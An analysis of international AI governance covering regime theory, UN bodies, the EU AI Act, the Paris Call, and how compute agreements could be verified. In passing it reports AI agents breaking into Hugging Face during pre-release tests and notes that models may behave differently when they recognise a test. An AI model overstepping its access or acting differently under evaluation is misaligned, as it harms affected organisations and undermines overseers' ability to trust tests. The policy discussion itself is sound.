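Governments share some principles. They endorsed safe AI that respects human rights in the OECD's principles, UNESCO's Recommendation, the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and the Compact. But Krasner's definition of principles includes beliefs about causes, and governments disagree about these. Some think a race between developers makes losing control of AI more likely, while others think strict rules are the greater danger because they would let a rival take the lead.

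The firmest norms come from existing human rights treaties. In September, 22 leaders called for a newer one, that developers should have their most capable models tested and report serious incidents. But the American government has made testing voluntary, so a developer in California cannot yet assume that its competitors will have their models tested.

No worldwide rule specifies which models a developer must test, what result should stop a release or whom the developer must inform after an accident. The EU's AI Act contains some rules of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and it requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

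The UN now has a Scientific Panel to collect evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue to discuss it, but it has no procedure for turning findings into binding obligations. If the Panel reported that a certain type of AI agent was unsafe, each government would decide for itself what to do.

Technical standards come closest to meeting the whole definition. Countries' standards bodies vote on drafts at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and world trade law encourages governments to use the finished standards. But these standards mostly cover how to describe, build and manage AI. ISO's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems but gives no criteria for deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

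#### Would a regime make any difference?

Susan Strange, a British scholar whose objection Krasner reports, thought the concept of regimes hid the power and interests that really drive states. She argued that regimes are easily upset when either changes. The American reversal on the UN's AI bodies after a change of president fits her view well. The Panel and the Dialogue survived the reversal, which counts slightly against her view, but nobody has shown that either body has changed what a developer does.

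Krasner thought that regimes could matter when states acting alone get results that all of them dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. He made an exception for zero-sum contests, in which each state cares only about its lead over the other. In case 1 of the race game, for example, both states get 3 if they restrain their developers and 2 if they race. An agreement therefore benefits a state that cares about its own result, but not one that cares only about its lead, which is zero either way.

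The prospects for an international regime for advanced AI depend partly on how the United States and China see their competition over the technology. They are more likely to agree on preventing a loss of control over AI systems, which would hurt both, than on who may have the most powerful chips.

### A regime complex

Ideas from two later papers fit AI governance better than the idea of a single regime. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) describes at least five sets of international rules on who may own seeds and the genes in them, made in different places by different groups of governments. It calls this a regime complex, an array of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them.

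Raustiala and Victor expected governments in a regime complex to behave in ways that are now visible in AI:

- Governments take each issue to the forum that suits them best. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), while the United States prefers its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica.
- Negotiators write clauses to keep one set of rules from interfering with another. The Assembly excluded military AI from the resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue, and civilian AI from its resolution on military AI.
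- Where interests conflict, negotiators choose broad wording and leave the details to whoever carries it out, as they did with AI governance "in the public interest".

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes on a spectrum between a single institution with comprehensive rules and scattered institutions with weak links or none. They expect a single institution only when nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad range of issues. The most powerful actors in AI do not, so a world AI organisation with authority over everyone is unlikely soon.

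Keohane and Victor also see advantages in a complex. When governments are uncertain about a problem and differ in what they are willing to do, several institutions can adapt more easily than one. But they do not think loose links are good in themselves, and they still expect a complex to be coherent, effective, accountable and clear in its rules, among other things. AI governance does fairly well on the quality of its evidence, thanks to the Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report, but badly on clear rules.

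Several scholars have applied the idea of a regime complex to AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concluded that the existing structure fitted that description, though at a very early stage. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places China's organisation in the same complex.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts the description for commercial AI but rejects it where states treat AI as a security contest. There, it argues, the rival powers are building "opposed security architectures", so their institutions do not govern a shared problem. This view fits export controls on chips reasonably well. It fits the incident channel less well, because the channel only makes sense if both powers see some dangers as shared.

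### The institutions outside the UN

| Institution | Members | Legal force | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | OECD members and other governments that choose to adopt them | Non-binding | Revised in May 2024 |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that volunteer to describe how they manage risks | Voluntary | Updated in May 2026 |
| AI summits | Differs from summit to summit | Non-binding declarations | New Delhi, February 2026 |
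| Council of Europe's AI convention | Open to European and other states; early signatories included the EU, the UK and the US | Binding on those that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies, including those of the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya; China was not a founder | Technical cooperation only | New name: International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
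| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries | Binding, including on foreign companies that sell in the EU | Transparency rules in effect since August 2026; duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| Technical standards bodies | National standards organisations, engineers and companies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires a standard | Europe's first standard from the committee supporting the AI Act, 2026 |
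| Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies at first | Non-binding | Signed on 9 November 2026 |

The United States and China both take part in the standards bodies and have attended AI summits, but neither forum puts binding duties on developers. The AI Act does, and it applies to companies from both countries, although neither government had a say in writing it. Its duties apply mainly once a company offers a model on the EU market, which leaves an important gap for advanced AI because models can cause harm before release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of unreleased models.

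The Council of Europe's convention binds states rather than companies. A government that ratifies it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but has more freedom in how it deals with private companies. It can also exempt activities that protect national security.

The G7's framework shows how quickly political attention can shift. Ministers welcomed companies' participation in it as a way to compare safety practices, and experts improved it in May 2026. A month later, G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the Hiroshima process, according to Brookings. The declarations focused on child protection, supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

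The summits have also moved from safety, the focus at Bletchley Park, towards the wider social effects of AI, as Mishra and Manger (2025) describe in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The network of safety institutes, which grew out of the early summits, has kept the original focus on testing.

### The Paris Call

The newest of these texts is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France held on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's breach, also signed, as did the developer responsible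 for the breach.

By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories made three main commitments:

1. They will develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, including misuse and loss of control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of them.
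2. They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and build in ways to shut down models under their control.
3. They will share information on serious incidents and develop early warnings. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown promise explicitly covers training and use inside the company. The Paris Call goes further here than the AI Act, since it covers the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began. But it is only a promise, and a shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem in time.

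Other commitments are weaker than they look. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a company argue that a particular test is unnecessary. The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little for an American developer at home, where the government requires no safety test before release. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models.

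Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

Even the signatories' priorities differ slightly between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

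The Paris Call could still be useful if the signatories carry out the first commitment. Comparable test results would help governments that cannot test models themselves, and the signatories need not wait for the United States or China to sign before producing them.

### Should the UN make the rules?

The UN's main advantage is that every country belongs to it, so its rules could also cover countries that start to build advanced AI later. Universal membership also makes the rules more legitimate, because a government is more likely to accept limits on its own companies if it helped to write them. Without universal membership, the gap in representation that the Advisory Body described would remain.

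The UN also offers more continuity than the AI summits, whose signatories vary from one meeting to the next and whose hosts can each change the topic. The Scientific Panel keeps its mandate for three years, although the Global Dialogue's future after 2027 is less certain.

#### Speed

Almost five years passed between Guterres's proposal for the Compact and the first Global Dialogue. Mishra and Manger called even the shorter wait, from the August 2025 resolution to the first session, "an eternity in AI timelines". Macron's meeting, by contrast, produced a signed text by the evening.

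The reply is that the UN is slow mainly when governments have to agree. The Scientific Panel, which does not need their approval for its findings, has published quickly. This is a good reason to let the UN collect and publish evidence, but not a reason to let it set rules, because governments have to agree on those.

#### Weak texts

A text negotiated among 193 governments tends to contain only what the most reluctant of them will accept. The drafts of Objective 5 became weaker in this way, and the Assembly's habit of adopting texts by consensus adds to the problem.

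UN members can vote instead, as they did on the Panel's appointment. They can also join a strict agreement gradually. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began under the UN's environment programme with a few dozen signatories, and every UN member has since ratified it. Small groups do not always write stronger texts, as the qualifications in the Paris Call show. Weak wording comes from conflicting interests as well as large numbers, but a larger group usually has more conflicts to settle.

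#### Authoritarian governments

In the General Assembly, a government that jails its critics has the same vote as a democracy. Such governments could support rules that strengthen their control over information at home and present those rules as AI safety measures. Just before the Compact was adopted, Russia tried to limit the UN's involvement in domestic affairs, which showed that this concern is realistic.

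Excluding these governments would not remove the danger from their AI. China has some of the world's leading developers, so an agreement on keeping advanced AI under control would be much less effective without China. But democracies can handle different AI issues in different forums. They can write stronger rules on surveillance in the Council of Europe and still negotiate with China about systems that could escape human control.

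#### Expertise

The UN has no laboratory that can test an advanced model, whereas national bodies have the staff and access to do so. Brookings reports, for example, that the American testing centre had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and announced more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The UN could hire experts, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did for nuclear inspections, but it is short of money. Mishra and Manger noted that its digital office had secured only a few posts and relied heavily on donations, while the organisation was cutting its workforce. The UN would do better to help other countries use the results of existing institutes than to build its own laboratory. Those countries would then need some way to judge the tests, which is one of the better arguments for capacity-building.

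#### Power over companies

The General Assembly cannot fine OpenAI or stop it from releasing a model, and neither can the G7, the OECD or the AI summits. Companies obey the governments of the places where they operate and sell, so an international agreement has to work through national law. The number of members in an agreement matters less than whether they include the United States, China and large markets such as the EU.

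### Should a smaller group make them?

A small group can meet this condition with far fewer negotiators. Rules on training advanced models could begin with the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, and a few others. These governments could also share sensitive information that no government would give to 192 others, such as how a model helps someone attack a power grid.

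None of the current small groups is well suited to the job. The G7 and the Paris Call do not include China. Pax Silica deals mostly with supply chains, and WAICO has no Western members. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is why Britain wants to use it in 2027, but it also covers subjects from debt to health and decides by consensus.

The most serious objection to small groups is that they exclude the people their decisions will affect. Supporters answer that a group can include others later. Three governments, including Sierra Leone's, joined the Paris Call in one day, and the G7 invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to its discussions in Évian. But countries that sign a finished text have not shaped it, and guests at the G7 have no veto. Excluded countries would have more influence if the group had to publish its drafts and respond to their comments before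 adopting a rule.

Small groups may also become rival blocs with incompatible tests. A group that includes both powers avoids this danger, but the two could agree on rules that protect their own lead. These problems are reasons to have countries outside the group review the rules, but not to wait for all 193 governments.

### Could the UN coordinate without making rules?

A middle view is that the UN should connect the work of other institutions and leave the rules to them. A participant in the Brookings discussion compared the UN in this role to the conductor of an orchestra. Mishra and Manger, one of whom works at the German foreign ministry, want the UN to be an "anchor for interoperability" alongside binding agreements such as the Council of Europe's convention.

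*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar proposal by the researchers Klein and Patrick for a "multi-multilateral" system, in which different states would join different institutions. The researchers expect mostly declarations and other non-binding agreements at first, which could lead to stronger ones.

Incident reporting shows what a coordinator could do. California has its own reporting law for serious AI incidents, the EU has the AI Act, and the OECD has a system for classifying incidents. The signatories of the Paris Call want to align their classifications, and the United States and China have not published theirs. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers but steals nothing. If one system counts this as an incident and another does not, nobody can tell whether such break-ins are becoming more common. California and New York have already coordinated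 their definitions. The Global Dialogue could ask governments to accept a common minimum definition and let each decide on penalties.

The UN cannot stop a government that dislikes a common definition from ignoring it or going to another forum. A shared definition is still useful even if only most governments adopt it, whereas a limit on dangerous models may fail because of one defector. Coordination is therefore a good role for the UN where countries mainly need to understand each other. It cannot substitute for a missing rule, because the UN has nothing to coordinate until somebody decides which models are too dangerous to release.

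The September call by 22 leaders, including the President of Finland, would allow such a division of labour. They asked "UN member states" to explore a new institution but did not say that it should belong to the UN. A few governments could found the institution and open it to any country that accepted the rules, and it could report to the General Assembly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

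### Two precedents

#### Rules that spread

In 1961, a few western European governments agreed to give plant breeders exclusive rights over new varieties, but most of the world still treated seeds and their genes as a common heritage that anyone could use. Raustiala and Victor explain that biotechnology made genetic material far more valuable in the 1970s and 1980s, and that companies pressed for stronger property rights.

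The idea became global in the 1990s, when governments included it in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Members must protect new plant varieties through patents, an effective system of their own, or both. Countries that wanted the benefits of membership had to accept this general duty even if they had not wanted breeders' rights, but they did not have to copy the European rules in detail.

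This case supports starting small, but also the objection about exclusion. Developing countries had supplied many of the original plants and wanted a share of the profits. They pursued this in other forums, including the UN's food agency and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and the different sets of rules conflicted for years.

#### A club that faded

In the 2000s the United States, which had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, set up the Asia-Pacific Partnership on clean energy, a group of six countries that included Australia, China and India. The partnership was small and included several of the largest polluters, both of which are supposed to be strengths of such groups, but it never became a model for the rest of the world and closed in 2011.

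Keohane and Victor partly blame the United States, which founded the partnership. Some members of President George W. Bush's administration opposed any effort to limit warming, so other countries did not trust the partnership's promised benefits. The American government soon decided that the partnership was too small and created a forum of 16 large emitters in 2007.

A universal treaty did little better than a small club at the time, because neither could make up for the reluctance of the largest emitters. Nearly every country belonged to the UN's climate convention, but its Kyoto Protocol set no emission targets for developing countries and the United States never ratified it. Keohane and Victor called its practical effect "narrow, thin and ultimately symbolic".

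#### What they suggest for AI

Unlike the climate partnership, the breeders' rules offered a benefit that outsiders could get only by accepting the rules. The Paris Call offers no such benefit. A government that refuses to sign does not lose access to chips or models, and a company that refuses can still sell its products in every signatory's market.

Governments could change that by requiring safety tests for access to their markets, as the EU partly does, or for buying advanced chips. The chip requirement would need American support, because American companies design most of those chips. It would also give poorer countries reason to suspect that safety was an excuse for controlling them. The dispute over seeds suggests offering them something in return from the start, such as a share of the computing power and a vote on later changes to the rules.

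## Could an agreement on advanced AI be verified and enforced?

Governments could verify only part of an agreement on advanced AI today. Inspectors could monitor the largest data centres if the host countries let them in, and satellites would find most other sites of that size. But nobody can yet prove what a large cluster of chips is computing without seeing the developer's secrets, and small hidden sites are very hard to find. No higher authority could punish the United States or China for cheating, so each would have to notice the other's cheating early enough to respond.

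### What inspectors would check

AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments, just as nuclear disarmament would, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, from an Australian think tank. A framework like the one Guterres requested in Barbados would probably contain four main duties:

| Duty | What works today | What is still research |
|---|---|---|
| Report or limit large training runs | Inspection of declared data centres, cloud companies' billing records, power meters | Tamper-resistant counters in chips; proof of what a cluster computed |
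| Test models before release | Tests by national institutes with the developer's agreement | Proof that the company released the model it had tested |
| Report serious incidents | Developers' reports, whistleblowers, complaints from victims | Reliable ways to find incidents that nobody reported |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Security audits and practice attacks | Devices that record everything leaving a cluster |

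Training runs are the easiest to check because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Tests are harder, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. For incidents, inspectors would have to find events that a company never recorded. Xinhua reported that Guterres also wanted more openness about near misses. These are even easier to conceal because they leave no victim to complain. Inspectors can only check how model weights are protected, because nobody can prove that a thief has not copied them.

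### Declared data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators described their declared computing accurately, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret. The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not affect most universities and small firms.

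*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, unlike most of the hardware that a treaty would need. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), inspectors would continuously verify chip use at declared sites, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic. Software can recognise AI training from similar signals with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

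Three methods could reveal more:

- **Counters in chips** would record how many operations each chip performs. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they are for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions, and another 4 years for them to spread widely enough.
- **Network taps** would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster. This would give inspectors raw evidence, which they would still have to compare with the rules.
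- **Repeating parts of the training** would test the developer's account. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors rerun random segments on computers that both sides trust.

The third method could require fairly little computing. If a developer divides its training record into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20, inspectors who rerun 100 segments at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. But they would miss a run that the developer left out of the record, so they also need meters to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site could have done.

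A chip registry would track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. This is practical because few companies make the essential parts. Three firms make the fast memory, for example, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. To check a chip's location later, a server could send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than 1 million dollars over several years.

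### Hidden data centres

The chance of finding a secret site depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. The last column below shows how long a site would need to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The figures assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training.

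| H100 equivalents | Power | How visible it is | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Satellites can usually see its unusually large cooling plant | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Its cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

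The detection limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single open-source analysis, whose software found every larger site in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but an operator could hide a larger one by disguising its cooling.

An agreement would be much easier to check if it limited only very large training runs. Four existing proposals set limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the highest limit, but three days to exceed the lowest.

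Investigators can also look for missing chips. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A registry can track new chips well, but governments would have to find existing chips when the agreement began.

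### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff the quickest methods to introduce. The value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 95 per cent. With 30 people, it is 26 per cent. Secret projects will need fewer people as AI does more of the research. A government could also choose loyal staff or threaten their families.

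National intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other side's permission, but their evidence is harder to use. A government that publishes it may expose an informant or a hacked computer, and other countries may not believe the government's claims if the evidence stays secret.

### Why quick detection matters

In the race game's first case, repeating the game could make restraint stable if both states threatened to race permanently after any cheating. This assumed they would notice cheating after one round. Slower detection lets the cheater keep its advantage for longer. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, *d*, which is how much a state values a point in the next round compared with one now.

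A state that always keeps the agreement gets 3 per round. A cheater gets 4 until the other state notices after *k* rounds, and 2 from then on, which is worth an average of 4(1 − *d*^*k*) + 2*d*^*k* per round. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good if:

*d*^*k* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

If detection takes three rounds, the cube of *d* must be at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.79. In *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Ueda (2021) derives the corresponding square-root condition for retaliation that starts one round late.

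The next table adds a heavier penalty that reduces the cheater's payoff after detection from 2 to 0:

| Rounds before detection | Lowest *d*, payoff of 2 after detection | Lowest *d*, payoff of 0 after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The heavier penalty leaves the cheater 3 points per round worse off than under mutual restraint, instead of 1. But the heavier penalty with detection after three rounds helps less than the light penalty with detection after one. The slower system would need a penalty of 7 points per round to match the faster one. The light penalty is also more believable, because a state that sees its rival racing wants to race anyway.

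The discount factor also includes the chance that the race continues. If a government values the next year at 95 per cent of this one but sees a 20 per cent chance that someone will win the race before then, its *d* is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. It would keep the agreement if detection took one year but not if it took three.

The model assumes that states always detect cheating eventually and never raise a false alarm. A false alarm would end the agreement for good. The model also shows only that restraint can last, not how two rivals would begin to cooperate, since it is also stable for both to keep racing forever.

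Payoffs and response times would also change as AI advances. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Because both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project would need only 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have less time to respond, so monitoring must become more intensive. In Gan's example, monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating after about 19 months, or after almost 32 months if its cost were halved.

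Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a pause in training would last longer if countries also limited the growth of their computing power. Gan also finds that, at the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. A cheat would still succeed about two times in three, however, so this level of detection would offer little reassurance if a single success could cause a disaster.

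### Institutional models

#### The nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with nuclear energy, farming and medicine, and in return they guarantee not to use the technology for weapons. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which the agency's inspectors can account for. The Advisory Body noted in its 2024 United Nations report that AI depends less on specific materials, that companies control much of it, and that AI weapons may be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but the same chip can train both dangerous and harmless models.

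The IAEA also depends on governments' consent. Iran has kept the agency's inspectors out of its enrichment sites since the war with Israel in 2025, so the agency cannot verify a stockpile that might be enough for ten weapons (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*). Even a government that accepts inspections can limit them. The planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia omits the Additional Protocol, the agency's strongest set of inspection rules (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). The agreement would allow inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. An AI agreement on those terms would not let inspectors visit undeclared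 data centres.

A more basic problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five powers to keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept full inspections, but an AI agreement would have to restrain the leading powers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) therefore suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear forces.

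Nuclear inspectors also had better instruments. Under an earlier missile treaty, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The measurements caused little disruption to the other side's forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour.

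#### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards that national authorities apply. Countries have a strong reason to comply, because others can refuse to recognise the safety certificates of those that fall short. The Advisory Body noted that aviation is a well-established technology whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, unlike general-purpose AI. Officials can also inspect an aircraft where it lands, whereas a developer can keep a dangerous model for internal use.

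Aviation's system for reporting near misses is easier to copy. In several countries, pilots can report their mistakes confidentially and often without punishment, which encourages them to do so. If an AI agreement penalised every reported incident, people would probably report few of them.

#### The Montreal Protocol

Governments knew which chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, only a few companies made them, and substitutes became available. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply. Only a few companies make AI chips, too, so trade restrictions could give countries a similar reason to join an AI agreement. However, countries could still make refrigerators without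 the banned chemicals, whereas the most capable AI has no substitute.

#### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and scientists for experiments that few countries could afford alone. Its members want the same knowledge, and most of its findings have no immediate commercial or military value. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) offers a blueprint for a similar institution for AI.

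A joint laboratory would help with verification because each government's own scientists could see its research. But members could still run secret projects at home, and they would hesitate to share results that gave them an advantage. A laboratory could therefore supplement inspections but not replace them.

### Is it time for an AI agency?

The Advisory Body did not recommend an agency in 2024, mainly because it found that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

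The members named three developments that might change their minds:

- the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain
- AI systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
- signs of superintelligence

The first now seems to apply. It required only the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems, and the Scientific Panel has since found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. The members also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. But the second reason for caution has become stronger, since the United States now opposes even the Panel.

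An agency cannot verify compliance with limits that governments have not agreed on, but it could begin other work before they do. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the treaty that gave it its main inspection work. An AI agency could start by investigating incidents and setting safety standards, two of the functions the Advisory Body listed, and by developing inspection methods for later use.

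### Objections

#### Better algorithms will defeat limits on computing

Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. If that amount halved every year, after three years a limit of 10^27 operations would have to fall to an eighth of its original level to cover equally capable models, and a hidden site would need an eighth as many chips. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, or divide a training run among many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

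Supporters can reply that someone still has to train the large model, and it is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the leading models. Governments could also restrict research on better algorithms, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might check compliance. Such rules would be far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to monitor scientists' work as well as their machines. Chip limits are therefore better for gaining time than for controlling AI permanently, and the years needed to develop secure counters could use up much of that time.

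#### Nobody can recall open-weight models

Modifying a published model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train it, so most limits on computing power would not apply. An agreement would have to require tests before publication, including tests of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Testing could work for future models but would not affect those already published. It would also restrict the models that poorer countries rely on most, so those countries would have good reason to demand a say in the tests.

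#### Inspectors could be spies

A government will not want a rival's inspectors near its best models, and companies have similar fears about competitors. Baker and colleagues suggest letting both sides examine the monitoring devices and doing the analysis on small, jointly secured clusters. Ansari thinks some conflict between privacy and verification will remain whatever technology is used.

Governments can also begin with what they can check from a distance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests but disagreed over on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained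 legal, and both countries continued them for decades. For AI, the equivalent would be to start with the largest data centres, which would leave smaller ones uncovered.

#### Nobody can punish a great power

The United States and China can both veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and either could leave an agreement. The US-Soviet arms treaty START allowed either side to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and Russia later suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START.

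In a repeated game, neither country needs a higher authority to enforce an agreement if it can respond to the other's cheating itself. Nuclear treaties relied on this ability to respond, but they left both sides with so many weapons that a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance. A small lead in AI might grow quickly, so a country would have to respond to cheating sooner.

Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless an outside authority renews their licence. If the United States controlled the licences, other countries would depend on its goodwill. Requiring several governments to approve each renewal would be fairer, but nobody has worked out the details, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let others switch off its most important data centres.
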